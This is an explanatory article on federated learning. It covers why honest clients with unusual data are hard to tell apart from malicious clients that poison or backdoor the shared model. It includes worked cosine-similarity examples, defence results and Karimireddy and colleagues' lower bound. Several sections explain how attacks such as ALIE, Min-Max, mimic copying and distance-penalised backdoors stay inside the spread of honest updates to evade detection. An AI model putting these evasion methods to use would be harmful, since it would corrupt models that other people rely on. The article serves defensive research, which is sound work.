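# Telling Malicious Clients from Honest Clients with Unusual Data in Federated Learning

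## Federated learning, uneven data and model poisoning

Federated learning is a method for training one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because the photos people take and the messages they type are useful for training image and language models, but much of this data is private.

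Leaving the data with the clients creates a security problem. Some clients may deliberately send back changes that damage the shared model. Others, such as a clinic that treats mostly one disease, send back changes that look unusual only because their data are unusual. The server's operator wants to exclude the attackers and keep the honest clients, but has little evidence for telling them apart.

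### One round of training

The model is a neural network, which can be treated here as a long list of numbers called parameters. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current global model. Each client adjusts the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the model's error on a batch of its own examples. It usually goes through its whole dataset several times, then returns the adjusted model. A client's update is the difference between the model it returns and the global model it received.

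The server then takes an average in which each client counts in proportion to the number of examples it trained on. This is federated averaging:

$$w_{t+1} \;=\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k} \;=\; w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the global model at the start of round $t$, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model that client $k$ sends back, and $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$ is its update. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples, and $n$ is the total number of examples held by the clients in that round. A client with 600 of the round's 6,000 examples moves the global model by a tenth of its update.

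The server receives each client's update and self-reported example count $n_k$, but never the examples. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, write that harmful updates are hard to catch partly because the server has no raw data to check what a client sends against, and partly because honest clients have different data, so their updates already differ a great deal from one another.

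### Five kinds of uneven data

Client data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when each client holds a random sample of everyone's data, as if someone had shuffled all the examples and dealt them out. McMahan and colleagues write $F_k(w)$ for the average error of model $w$ on client $k$'s data and $f(w)$ for its average error on everyone's data. When the data are IID, the expected value of $F_k(w)$ equals $f(w)$. When they are non-IID, $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of $f$. Real clients have non-IID data, since a phone, for example, holds what one person photographs and types.

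Real federated datasets are hard to obtain, so researchers mostly take a public dataset and split it unevenly among simulated clients. Li, Diao and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos*, describe six ways to do this. They defend the practice because it lets the experimenter control how uneven the split is, but they concede that it may not capture real distributions. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Two Heads Are Better than One*, use five kinds of split to test GeminiGuard, a defence that clusters the clients' models and then scores them. All but the probability-based split match methods in the 2021 paper.

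- Dirichlet label skew. For each class, a random draw from the Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over ways of cutting a whole into shares) decides what share of the examples each client gets. The smaller the parameter alpha, the more uneven the shares, and a client may get none of some classes. A hospital that specialises in a few diseases is a real case of label skew.
- Probability-based label skew. Clients fall into $G$ groups, each with its own main class or classes. An example goes to the group for its class with probability $q$, and to each other group with probability $(1-q)/(G-1)$. A higher $q$ gives a more uneven split.
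- A fixed number of labels. Every client holds examples from the same number of classes, two in GeminiGuard's default setting, and nothing from the rest.
- Feature noise. The experimenter splits the data evenly, then adds random noise to the inputs. Client $i$ of $N$ gets Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma i/N$, so the images grow noisier from one client to the next. This imitates differences in the inputs themselves, such as the slant and stroke width of different people's handwriting.
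- Quantity skew. Clients may have a similar mix of classes but hold datasets of very different sizes, again according to a Dirichlet draw.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the splits with three clients, ten classes and 150 examples per client. The table shows two kinds of label skew with the same numbers. The probability-based rows show expected counts for $q = 0.4$ and ten groups, one per class.

| Split | Client | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
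|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | A, B and C alike | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Probability-based | A | 60 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Probability-based | B | 10 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Probability-based | C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Two labels each | A | 75 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
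| Two labels each | B | 0 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two labels each | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 75 |

Under the two-label split, client A follows every instruction and still trains on nothing but 0s and 3s.

Uneven data lower the shared model's accuracy even when nobody attacks it, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence of an attack. In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) reported that accuracy fell by up to about 55% when each client held a single class. Lyu and colleagues found smaller losses with milder splits. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten classes, accuracy without any attack was 91.0% for IID data, 87.8% with feature noise, 81.2% with two labels per client and 80.8% with quantity skew. The quantity skew result is surprising because Li and colleagues had found in 2021 that unequal dataset sizes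 made little difference to federated averaging. In the 2021 study, all ten clients took part in every round, whereas Lyu and colleagues drew ten clients from a hundred each time, which may explain some of the gap.

### What malicious clients do

In data poisoning, a malicious client changes its training examples, for instance by relabelling pictures of horses as deer, and then trains as instructed. In model poisoning, it changes the update it sends. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) drew this distinction between corrupting the dataset and corrupting the learning process in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020) treats data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, because a client that controls its own messages can directly send any update that corrupted data would produce.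 It can also send updates that no dataset would produce. Fang and colleagues point out that a single client can take over the model this way if the server uses plain averaging. If the client's update has weight $n_k/n$ in the average, the client can multiply it by $n/n_k$ to cancel the weighting.

Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy across the board until the model is useless, which might suit a competitor of the company that runs it. A backdoor attack makes the model err only on inputs that the attacker chooses. Often these are images with a particular mark, the trigger, which the model then assigns to a class of the attacker's choice. A trigger is not essential: Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023), in *FedGT*, simulate clients that relabel melanomas as moles, so that the shared model passes cancers as harmless. On all other inputs a model with a backdoor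 works normally. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) links this to the frequent failure of defences against untargeted attacks when the attack is targeted. (Usage varies. Wang and colleagues, for example, treat model poisoning as untargeted and list backdoor attacks separately.)

Most work on defences assumes a similar attacker, who controls some of the clients but fewer than half, either by breaking into real ones or by enrolling fake ones. Fang and colleagues note that manipulating the model would be easy with more than half. The malicious clients can coordinate and can send anything they like. They know the global model, because the server sends it to them, but may or may not know how the server combines the updates. Lyu and colleagues assume that malicious clients cannot see other clients' models. Fang and colleagues also consider an attacker who can, mainly to find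 an upper limit on the damage.

The limit of one half applies to the clients as a whole, and the malicious share in a single round can still reach or exceed it. In GeminiGuard's default setting, 20 of the 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten clients per round. If every client is equally likely to be drawn, half or more of the ten will be malicious in about one round in forty.

### Missed attackers and flagged honest clients

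A server that tries to remove malicious clients can miss an attacker or flag an honest client, which is a false positive. Papers differ in how they count false positives, but the harm false positives cause is clear enough.

If a defense misses an attacker, the attacker's updates stay in the average and every client receives the damaged model. One missed update may be enough to implant a backdoor. *BaFFLe* (2020), a paper on detecting backdoors, describes attacks in which a single client does this with a single update.

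A false positive deprives the model of honest data. The loss is small if the flagged client's data resemble everyone else's. But if the client is the only one with examples of some disease, the model may never learn to recognise it and will then serve that client's patients badly. Xhemrishi and colleagues use a weight to set the trade-off between false positives and missed attackers. They advise keeping missed attackers near zero when the attack is powerful, and keeping false positives low when clients' data vary widely, to avoid penalising "correct and unique data points". These recommendations conflict when the attack is powerful and the data also vary widely.

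### When the server cannot see single updates

In the cases discussed so far, the server could examine each update, but many designs prevent this because updates leak information about the data behind them. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a keyboard model with at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary. An update has non-zero entries only for words the person has recently typed, so anyone who reads it can list those words.

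Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing else about them. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 3, 5 and 4. A and B agree on 20, A and C on 7, and B and C on 11. A sends 3 + 20 + 7 = 30, B sends 5 − 20 + 11 = −4, and C sends 4 − 7 − 11 = −14. These add up to 12, as do the original values, but none of the three messages reveals its sender's value. The full protocol does this for every parameter, using arithmetic that makes each message look uniformly random, and still works if some clients drop out partway.

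Bonawitz and colleagues assume honest clients and a server that may try to learn too much about their data. Research on poisoning usually assumes an honest server and some malicious clients. The two kinds of protection conflict because most detectors compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. *BaFFLe* states that nobody can stop clients from submitting poisoned updates without inspecting each update.

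FedGT, by Xhemrishi and colleagues, is a compromise between privacy and detection. It borrows from medical testing, where a laboratory can pool samples and test the pools. In the main experiments, 15 clients form eight overlapping groups of four, and the server receives only the combined model of each group. It tests these eight models on a validation set of 100 examples, clusters them, and treats the best-performing cluster as free of attackers. It then uses the pattern of clean and suspect groups to identify which clients are probably malicious, much as an error-correcting code locates wrong bits in a message. Each client has less privacy than under ordinary secure aggregation, because its model is summed with three others instead of fourteen. The scheme fails when every group contains an attacker, since all the groups then look suspect and the server flags every client.

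FedGT's 2023 results on ISIC2019 show both errors. The experimenters divided this collection of skin-lesion images among 15 clients, mainly by imaging system. When five clients relabelled melanomas and there was no defence, the model classified 38.7% of melanomas as moles. One version of FedGT cut this to 17.7%, but it removed so many honest clients that accuracy averaged over the classes fell from 60.3% to 54.9%. Another version, which flags only as many clients as it estimates to be malicious, cut the misclassification rate to 22.7% and kept average accuracy at 61.4%.

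In a single run with no attackers, the sparing version reduced the share of melanomas misclassified as moles from 25.9% to 16.1%, with almost no loss of average accuracy. Any client it removed was therefore honest. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that some honest clients have such extreme data that the model does better without them. But the test set was a random sample of the whole collection, so these figures do not measure how well the model worked on images like those of the excluded clients.

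## Why honest updates from unusual data look like attacks

Honest clients in the same round start from the same global model, so their updates differ only because of their data and chance. *BOBA* (Bao and He, 2022), a defence for clients with different mixes of classes, separates these two causes. It uses each client's gradient, the direction in which the model's error on that client's data rises fastest. A training step moves the model in the opposite direction. Part of a gradient's distance from the honest average is sampling noise, which shrinks as the client uses more examples. The rest arises because the client's data follow a different distribution, so it is zero for IID data, and extra examples from the same client do not reduce it.

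Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, bound the second part with a single number, the heterogeneity $\zeta^2$:

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{k \in G} \lVert \nabla F_k(w) - \nabla F(w) \rVert^2 \;\le\; \zeta^2$$

Here $G$ is the set of honest clients, $\nabla F_k(w)$ is client $k$'s gradient at model $w$, and $\nabla F(w)$ is the average gradient over honest clients.

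Local training then widens the gap. In GeminiGuard's experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a client with an equal share of the data has 500 images. It goes through them five times in batches of 64, taking 40 steps. After each step, the client computes its next gradient from its own adjusted model, so it keeps moving towards the parameters that best suit its own data. Researchers call this client drift. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) notes that averaging drifted models can produce parameters that are not the best ones for the clients' combined data.

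### A worked example with three classes

Take a model that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and birds. Its earlier layers turn each photograph into a list of numbers $h$, its representation. The output layer has a row of weights $w_k$ for each class, and multiplying that row by $h$ gives the class's score. A standard formula, softmax, turns the three scores into probabilities $p_k$ that add up to 1. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, derive the gradient for the output layer. For a linear output layer and a step size of 1, one photograph changes row $k$ by

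$$\Delta w_k = (y_k - p_k)\,h$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for the others. The labelled class's row moves towards the photograph's representation. The other rows move away from it.

To keep the arithmetic short, let every cat have the representation (1, 0, 0), every dog (0, 1, 0) and every bird (0, 0, 1). *SCALA* (2024), a method for training on skewed labels, also assumes in its analysis that the classes' representations are at right angles. Let the model be untrained, so that each class has probability 1/3. Three clients each take one step, averaged over their photographs:

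- The balanced client has equal numbers of cats, dogs and birds.
- The cats-only client is honest and has nothing but cats.
- The label-flipping client is malicious. It has balanced data but labels every cat as a dog.

Their output-layer updates are as follows, with rows for the cat, dog and bird weights:

$$
\text{balanced: } \tfrac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1\\ -1 & 2 & -1\\ -1 & -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}
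\quad
\text{cats-only: } \tfrac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 & 0\\ -3 & 0 & 0\\ -3 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}
\quad
\text{flipping: } \tfrac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 & -1\\ 2 & 2 & -1\\ -1 & -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}
$$

A server can compare two updates by treating each as a vector of nine numbers. Cosine similarity measures how closely the vectors point the same way, from 1 (the same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The factor 1/9 cancels, leaving 9/(√18 × √18) = 0.50 for the balanced and flipping updates and 18/(√18 × √54) = 0.58 for the balanced and cats-only updates.

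| Updates compared | Cosine similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced and cats-only | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Balanced and flipping | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Cats-only and flipping | −0.29 | 1.05 |

The updates from the honest cats-only client and the attacker differ from the balanced client's update by almost the same angle, and the honest one is farther away. The honest update is 1.7 times as long as the other two, because all the client's photographs change the same weights. If the attacker relabels only half its cat photographs, its update's similarity to the balanced client's rises to 0.87 and the distance between them falls to 0.24. Any cut-off strict enough to remove that attacker would also remove the cats-only client.

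Now suppose there are three honest clients, one with only cats, one with only dogs and one with only birds. Their updates average to exactly the balanced update. Each honest update is 0.67 from that average, so the mean squared distance is 0.44. The attacker's update is only 0.47 from the average, closer than any honest client's.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, build a theory on this comparison by separately bounding how far honest gradients and gradients from mislabelled data can lie from the honest average. The second bound exists only because these attackers poison their labels, not their updates.

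Direction still provides some information that distance does not. Bao and He show that when clients differ only in their mix of classes, each honest client's expected gradient is an average of the single-class gradients, weighted by each class's share of the client's data. In the example, the three single-class updates are the corners of a triangle, and every honest client's update falls inside it. The flipping client's update falls outside, because no mix of correctly labelled photographs lowers the cat row in response to cats. In Bao and He's 2022 experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, honest gradients varied mostly in nine directions, one fewer than the number of classes, as the theory predicts.

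But the result applies only to gradients at the shared model, before any drift, and assumes that all clients' cats look alike. A malicious client can also land inside the triangle by copying an honest client's update.

### Changes in the last layers

Real cats and dogs share features, so their representations overlap. Suppose the dot product of a cat's representation and a dog's is 0.5 instead of 0. One step by the cats-only client then raises the cat score of every dog photograph by 1/3 and lowers its dog score by 1/6. After enough steps, the client's model labels dogs as cats.

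*Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* proves more generally that if one class outnumbers another by enough, local training tends to lower the rarer class's score on its own examples. The imbalance needed depends partly on how much the representations overlap. In a 2022 experiment with five clients on unevenly split CIFAR-10, local training cut accuracy to almost zero on the classes a client lacked and raised it above the global model's on the client's most common classes.

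Labels affect the output layer most directly, and honest clients' models differ most there. In *No Fear of Heterogeneity*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten honest clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. They compared the clients' models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similar two networks' internal values are on the same inputs. Similarity fell with depth and was lowest at the output layer. Retraining only that layer on everyone's data raised the global model's accuracy from 58.6% to 64.7%, so a good part of the damage was in that layer. *Internal Cross-layer Gradients for Extending Homogeneity to Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (2023) also found that deeper layers were less alike in two larger kinds of network.

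Attacks that change labels also act on the same layer. Jebreel and colleagues point out that honest clients and label flippers pull the weights of the two affected classes in opposite directions. As training goes on, errors on the other classes shrink while this conflict remains, so the attack should become easier to see. This happens in the example when the global model already gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The flipping client's similarity to the balanced client falls from 0.50 to −0.23, while the cats-only client's stays at 0.58.

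Jebreel and colleagues report that their signal works under different data distributions. But Peng and colleagues found that LFighter, a defence that compares the same output-layer gradients, did worse when clients' data differed strongly.

The difficulty also appears in LoRA, a fine-tuning method in which clients train two small matrices, A and B, instead of a layer's full weights. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) reports that the B matrix, which produces the output, shifts strongly both when updates are poisoned and when honest clients have different data. A detector that relied on B would tend to flag honest clients.

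### Honest outliers

Uneven data therefore spread honest updates out, leaving some far from the rest. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, lists other causes, such as device quality, sensor type and how often a client takes part.

The attacker may not be an outlier. *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared an attacker's updates with honest ones on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3. One malicious client planted a backdoor triggered by a pattern of pixels. Its updates were slightly shorter than those of most honest clients, and its last-layer weights lay in the middle of the range. Detectors more often misjudged honest clients whose updates were longer and more variable. The experiment had only one attacker and one kind of trigger, and *Coward* proposes a competing method, but the result fits the example, in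 which the cats-only client sent the longest update.

Honest updates may also form several separate groups. *SpectralKrum* (2025) warns that Krum, a rule that selects the update closest to its neighbours, may then switch between groups from round to round or pick an update that an attacker has placed between them. The underlying problem, according to Karimireddy and colleagues, is that no single client represents the whole dataset when the data vary.

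### Room for an attacker

The second effect of the spread is that an attacker can do more harm without standing out. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes several attacks that use this room. One of them, ALIE (short for "a little is enough"), sets each parameter of the malicious update separately, at a value that would be plausible for an honest client. In simplified form, the attacker sends

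$$\Delta_j^{\text{mal}} = \mu_j - z\,\sigma_j$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates for parameter $j$, and $z$ is a small number.

Suppose the honest mean for some parameter is 0.10 and malicious clients send a value $z = 1.5$ standard deviations below it. If the data are nearly IID and the standard deviation is 0.02, they send 0.07. With 20% of clients malicious, the overall average falls from 0.10 to 0.094. If uneven data raise the standard deviation to 0.20, they send −0.20, which has the opposite sign but is still only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. The overall average then falls to 0.04, a drop ten times as large with the same $z$ and the same share of malicious clients.

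Even small shifts matter if they are always in the same direction. Karimireddy and colleagues describe attacks on IID data that add a bias at every step. The bias is too small to notice in any one round, but it accumulates until training fails.

The Min-Max attack keeps the malicious update no farther from any honest update than the two farthest honest updates are from each other. Suppose half of the honest updates sit at −1 along some direction and half at +1, so the limit is 2. The attacker can start in the middle and move 1.7 in a harmful direction at right angles. If the honest updates sat at −0.1 and +0.1, the attacker could move only 0.17.

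Backdoor attackers can include closeness to honest clients in their training. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BoBa*, a backdoor detector unrelated to BOBA despite its name, give the general form, in which the attacker minimises

$$L(D_{\text{mal}}) + \lambda L(D_{\text{train}}) + \rho\,\lVert \delta_{\text{mal}} - \bar\delta_{\text{ben}} \rVert$$

The first term is the error on the inputs the attacker wants misclassified, measured against the attacker's chosen labels. The second is the error on clean data, and the third is the distance from the average honest update. A larger $\rho$ makes the update harder to detect but usually makes the backdoor less effective.

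These attacks need an estimate of the updates honest clients send. An attacker who cannot see those updates could estimate them by training honestly on its own data. This estimate is less accurate when data differ more between clients, which gives the server a small advantage.

### Distances between honest and malicious models

Lyu and colleagues measured how these effects change the models a server receives. They fed the same inputs to pairs of models and calculated the distance between their activations at each layer. With IID data, two honest models were usually closest together, two malicious models were somewhat farther apart, and an honest and a malicious model were farthest apart. Under Dirichlet label skew and the two-label split, the three distances became more similar but were still generally distinguishable.

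They also projected the updates onto a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points near one another, using CIFAR-10 and BadNets, a backdoor attack that adds a visible mark to training images. The honest and malicious updates were easier to tell apart with IID data than with two labels per client, where the honest updates spread out towards the malicious ones. The layer distances are better evidence than this projection because t-SNE can distort the gaps between groups. Those distances suggest that uneven data weaken the signal without erasing it, at least for attackers who don't try to hide.

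### Which kinds of skew resemble which attacks

Label skew most closely resembles label flipping. In the example, suppose a malicious client has only cat photographs and labels them all as dogs. These photographs change the three rows by −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3, the same amounts as an honest dogs-only client's would, but along the cat representation instead of the dog one. The more the two representations overlap, the more alike the updates are. Many networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each class's score, and the two clients change these biases identically. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that different kinds of non-IID data need different defences. For the case where each client has a single class, they assume that there are fewer attackers than clients that hold the target class.

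A client with few classes can also look like an untargeted attacker if the server tests its model. If the test data has ten equally common classes, a model that predicts only two of them is right at most 20% of the time.

Quantity skew probably resembles attacks that enlarge an update. With five passes in batches of 64, a client with 100 images takes 10 steps and a client with 2,000 images takes 160. The second client's model may end up much farther from the global model, even if both clients have the same mix of classes. An honest client with many rare inputs could also resemble an attacker, because edge-case backdoors use unusual but real inputs as triggers.

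Lyu and colleagues tested nine earlier defences on CIFAR-10, and their results give an indirect check. The table shows the median percentage of triggered images that the model misclassified as the attacker wanted.

| Backdoor attack | IID | Dirichlet | Probability-based | Two labels | Feature noise | Quantity skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (visible mark) | 4 | 15 | 9 | 15 | 9 | 26 |
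| DBA (trigger split among clients) | 4 | 14 | 9 | 26 | 10 | 21 |
| Edge-case (rare inputs) | 6 | 13 | 9 | 19 | 9 | 16 |
| Neurotoxin (rarely changed weights) | 6 | 16 | 9 | 19 | 9 | 23 |
| IBA (hard-to-remove backdoor) | 5 | 14 | 9 | 21 | 11 | 20 |

The type of skew matters more than the type of backdoor. The two-label split and quantity skew generally helped attackers most, while feature noise and the probability-based split helped them least. However, the probability-based split was mild, with a setting of 0.3. If that is the share $q$ and there is one group per class, only 30% of a client's data comes from its main class. These figures measure missed attacks, so we can't tell from them which honest clients the defences removed.

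## What no server can decide from the updates alone

The defences tested so far all let some attackers through. A better design might catch more of them, but there is a limit to what any defence can do using only the updates. Karimireddy and colleagues proved this by constructing two situations in which the server receives exactly the same updates but should produce different models.

### Two situations with the same updates

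Ten clients train a model with one parameter $w$, and each sends its gradient. Eight clients send $w$ and two send $w - 2.5$. A client's gradient is zero at the value of $w$ that fits its data best, so the eight clients do best with $w = 0$ and the other two appear to do best with $w = 2.5$.

Suppose all ten clients are honest. The average gradient is $w - 0.5$, so the best model for everyone's data is $w = 0.5$. The eight gradients lie 0.5 from the average and the other two lie 2 from it, which makes the heterogeneity (8 × 0.25 + 2 × 4)/10 = 1.

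Now suppose the two clients are malicious. The average honest gradient is $w$ and the best model is $w = 0$. The malicious clients have no data that favour 2.5. They subtract 2.5 from whatever model the server sends and return the result.

The server receives the same ten gradients in both situations, whichever model it sends out and however many rounds it runs, so it has no basis for choosing different final models. The gradient error is the size of the average honest gradient at the final model, which is $|w - 0.5|$ if everyone is honest and $|w|$ if the two clients are malicious. These errors add up to at least 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. Choosing $w = 0.25$ gives an error of 0.25 in both situations. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the expected errors also add up to at least 0.5.

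For the same reason, a detector that flags these two clients 95% of the time when they are malicious also flags them just as often when they are honest.

The attackers could even follow the training procedure, by inventing a dataset that produces the gradient $w - 2.5$ and training on it. The two situations would then differ only in where the data came from, which the server can't determine from the updates.

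### The general bound

This example is a simplified illustration of a theorem by Karimireddy and colleagues, with small numbers put into the construction from their proof. The theorem states that for every training algorithm there is some set of clients, with malicious fraction $\delta$ and heterogeneity at most $\zeta^2$, for which

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla F(\hat w) \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{4}\,\delta\,\zeta^2$$

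Here $\hat w$ is the final model and $\nabla F$ is the average honest gradient. The constant 1/4 comes from the proof. The theorem gives only the order of the error, $\delta\zeta^2$. With $\delta = 0.2$ and $\zeta^2 = 1$, the formula gives 0.05, slightly less than the squared error of 0.0625 in the example.

More rounds and larger batches do not lower this bound. Each client in the proof has a bowl-shaped error curve with one lowest point, so the difficulty does not come from the complicated error surfaces of neural networks. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, a 2026 paper, still takes as given that no server can exactly minimise the honest clients' average error when malicious clients are present.

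The bound disappears if $\zeta^2$ is zero, because honest clients then all send the same gradient and the server can follow the majority. It also grows only in proportion to the heterogeneity, which limits what an attacker can gain by posing as an honest client with unusual data. If the two clients sent $w - 100$ instead, they could be honest only if the heterogeneity were 1,600. A server that somehow knew the heterogeneity never exceeded 1 could safely reject them.

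The theorem concerns the worst case. It doesn't imply that every uneven dataset hides every attacker, and many real attackers are less careful than the one in the theorem.

### Copying an honest client

In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues also devised, all the malicious clients send copies of one honest client's update. This gives that client's data too much weight. No test on a single round's updates can distinguish the copies from the original.

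During roughly the first pass through the data, the attackers find the direction in which honest updates vary most. They then copy a client whose updates lie far out in that direction. To do this, they must see other clients' updates. An attacker who can't see them would have to imitate an unusual client by training on similar data.

In experiments from 2020 to 2022, Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with 20 honest and five malicious clients. For the non-IID split they sorted the digits by label and gave each honest client an equal slice, so most clients held a single digit. The table shows test accuracy averaged over three runs.

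| How the server combines updates | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.20% | 92.73% |
| Krum (picks the update closest to its neighbours) | 90.36% | 37.33% |
| Coordinate-wise median (takes the middle value of each parameter) | 90.80% | 64.27% |
| Geometric median (minimises the total distance to the updates) | 92.92% | 78.93% |
| Centred clipping (limits how far each update can pull) | 93.16% | 91.53% |

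The plain average did better than the rules meant to protect against malicious clients. With five copies of the target's update, the target's share of the average rises from 5% to 24%, but the other 19 honest clients still contribute 76%. Krum uses only one update per round. Six identical updates are at zero distance from one another, so Krum is likely to pick one of them and train the model on one client's digit. The figures for some rules are uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points for Krum and 9 for the geometric median.

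A server could defeat exact copying without identifying the original by keeping any one of the six identical updates and dropping the other five. This would restore the honest average. But the attackers could add a little noise to each copy. The server would then have to decide how similar two honest clients' updates can be, and with a strict limit it would drop honest clients that happen to have similar data.

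### How close a server can get to the bound

Existing methods come within a constant factor of the lower bound. Theory papers describe a robust aggregation rule by its robustness coefficient $\kappa$, where smaller is better. Whatever the malicious clients send, the squared distance between the rule's output and the average honest update is at most $\kappa$ times the honest updates' mean squared distance from that average.

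Karimireddy and colleagues reached the bound on average over random groupings of the clients, for rules that they combined with a grouping step called bucketing. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, removed the dependence on chance. They proved that after $T$ rounds of training with full gradients, the squared gradient error is at most

$$4\kappa\zeta^2 + \frac{\text{constant}}{T}$$

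Only the second term shrinks with training. They also gave a way to make $\kappa$ proportional to $\delta$, as long as the malicious fraction stays a fixed distance below one half. The remaining error is then of order $\delta\zeta^2$, the same as in the lower bound.

The constants can still be large. No rule can have $\kappa$ below $\delta/(1 - 2\delta)$, which is 1/3 when a fifth of the clients are malicious. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists the values of $\kappa$ that researchers have proved for common rules. At the same malicious fraction, the listed formulas give 8 for Krum, 7.1 for the coordinate-wise median and 2.7 for the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter. These are worst-case guarantees, so a rule may do much better in practice.

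Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, looked for the lasting error in experiments with 17 clients, four of them malicious. They compared four robust rules with an ideal server that was given the honest clients' identities and averaged only their updates. Having clients send a running average of recent gradients, known as momentum, reduced the error from small batches, but the robust rules still did worse than the ideal server on unevenly split MNIST and CIFAR-10.

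On MNIST with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, a gap remained even when nobody attacked. The ten-client example shows why a robust rule can leave such a gap. If the two unusual clients are malicious, the eight honest gradients are identical, so their mean squared distance from the average is zero. The definition of $\kappa$ then allows no error, and the rule must return $w$. It receives the same gradients when everyone is honest, so it must return $w$ again, although the true average is $w - 0.5$. Its squared error is 0.25, a quarter of the heterogeneity. Ruan and colleagues cite a general result that gives the same minimum ratio, which is the number of malicious clients the rule is built to withstand divided by the number of remaining clients, or 2/8 here.

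### When honest clients agree on the best model

The lower bound depends on honest clients wanting different models. Karimireddy and colleagues replace the fixed limit $\zeta^2$ with one that shrinks as training approaches the optimum:

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{k \in G} \lVert \nabla F_k(w) - \nabla F(w) \rVert^2 \;\le\; B^2\,\lVert \nabla F(w) \rVert^2$$

At the optimum the average honest gradient is zero, so the right-hand side is zero and every honest client's gradient must be zero too. A single model therefore suits all of them. This can happen when a model is overparameterised, meaning it has enough parameters to fit every honest client's training examples.

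In the ten-client example, this condition means that the clients cannot all be honest, because at $w = 0.5$ the average gradient would be zero but the individual gradients would be 0.5 and −2. A server that could rely on the condition would conclude that the two clients were malicious and choose $w = 0$. More generally, honest gradients converge as training goes on, so an attacker who keeps pulling the model toward a different point becomes easier to spot.

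Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the exact optimum, provided that

$$B^2 < \frac{1}{60\,c\,\delta}$$

where $c$ measures the error of the aggregation rule. This is a strict requirement. Their proof gives $c$ a value of at least 16 for the geometric median with bucketing. If a fifth of the clients are malicious, $B^2$ must be below about 0.005, so honest gradients can typically differ from their average by only about 7% of its length. The earlier example with one cats-only, one dogs-only and one birds-only client is far outside this range. Its mean squared distance of 0.44 is twice the squared length of the average, so $B^2$ must be at least 2.

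Some evidence suggests that larger models help. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a small network on unevenly split MNIST, with three malicious clients out of 20, and found that $B^2$ fell as they widened the network. They consider overparameterisation typical of realistic settings. But extra parameters cannot reconcile conflicting data. If two hospitals give identical scans different diagnoses, no model of any size can fit both sets of labels.

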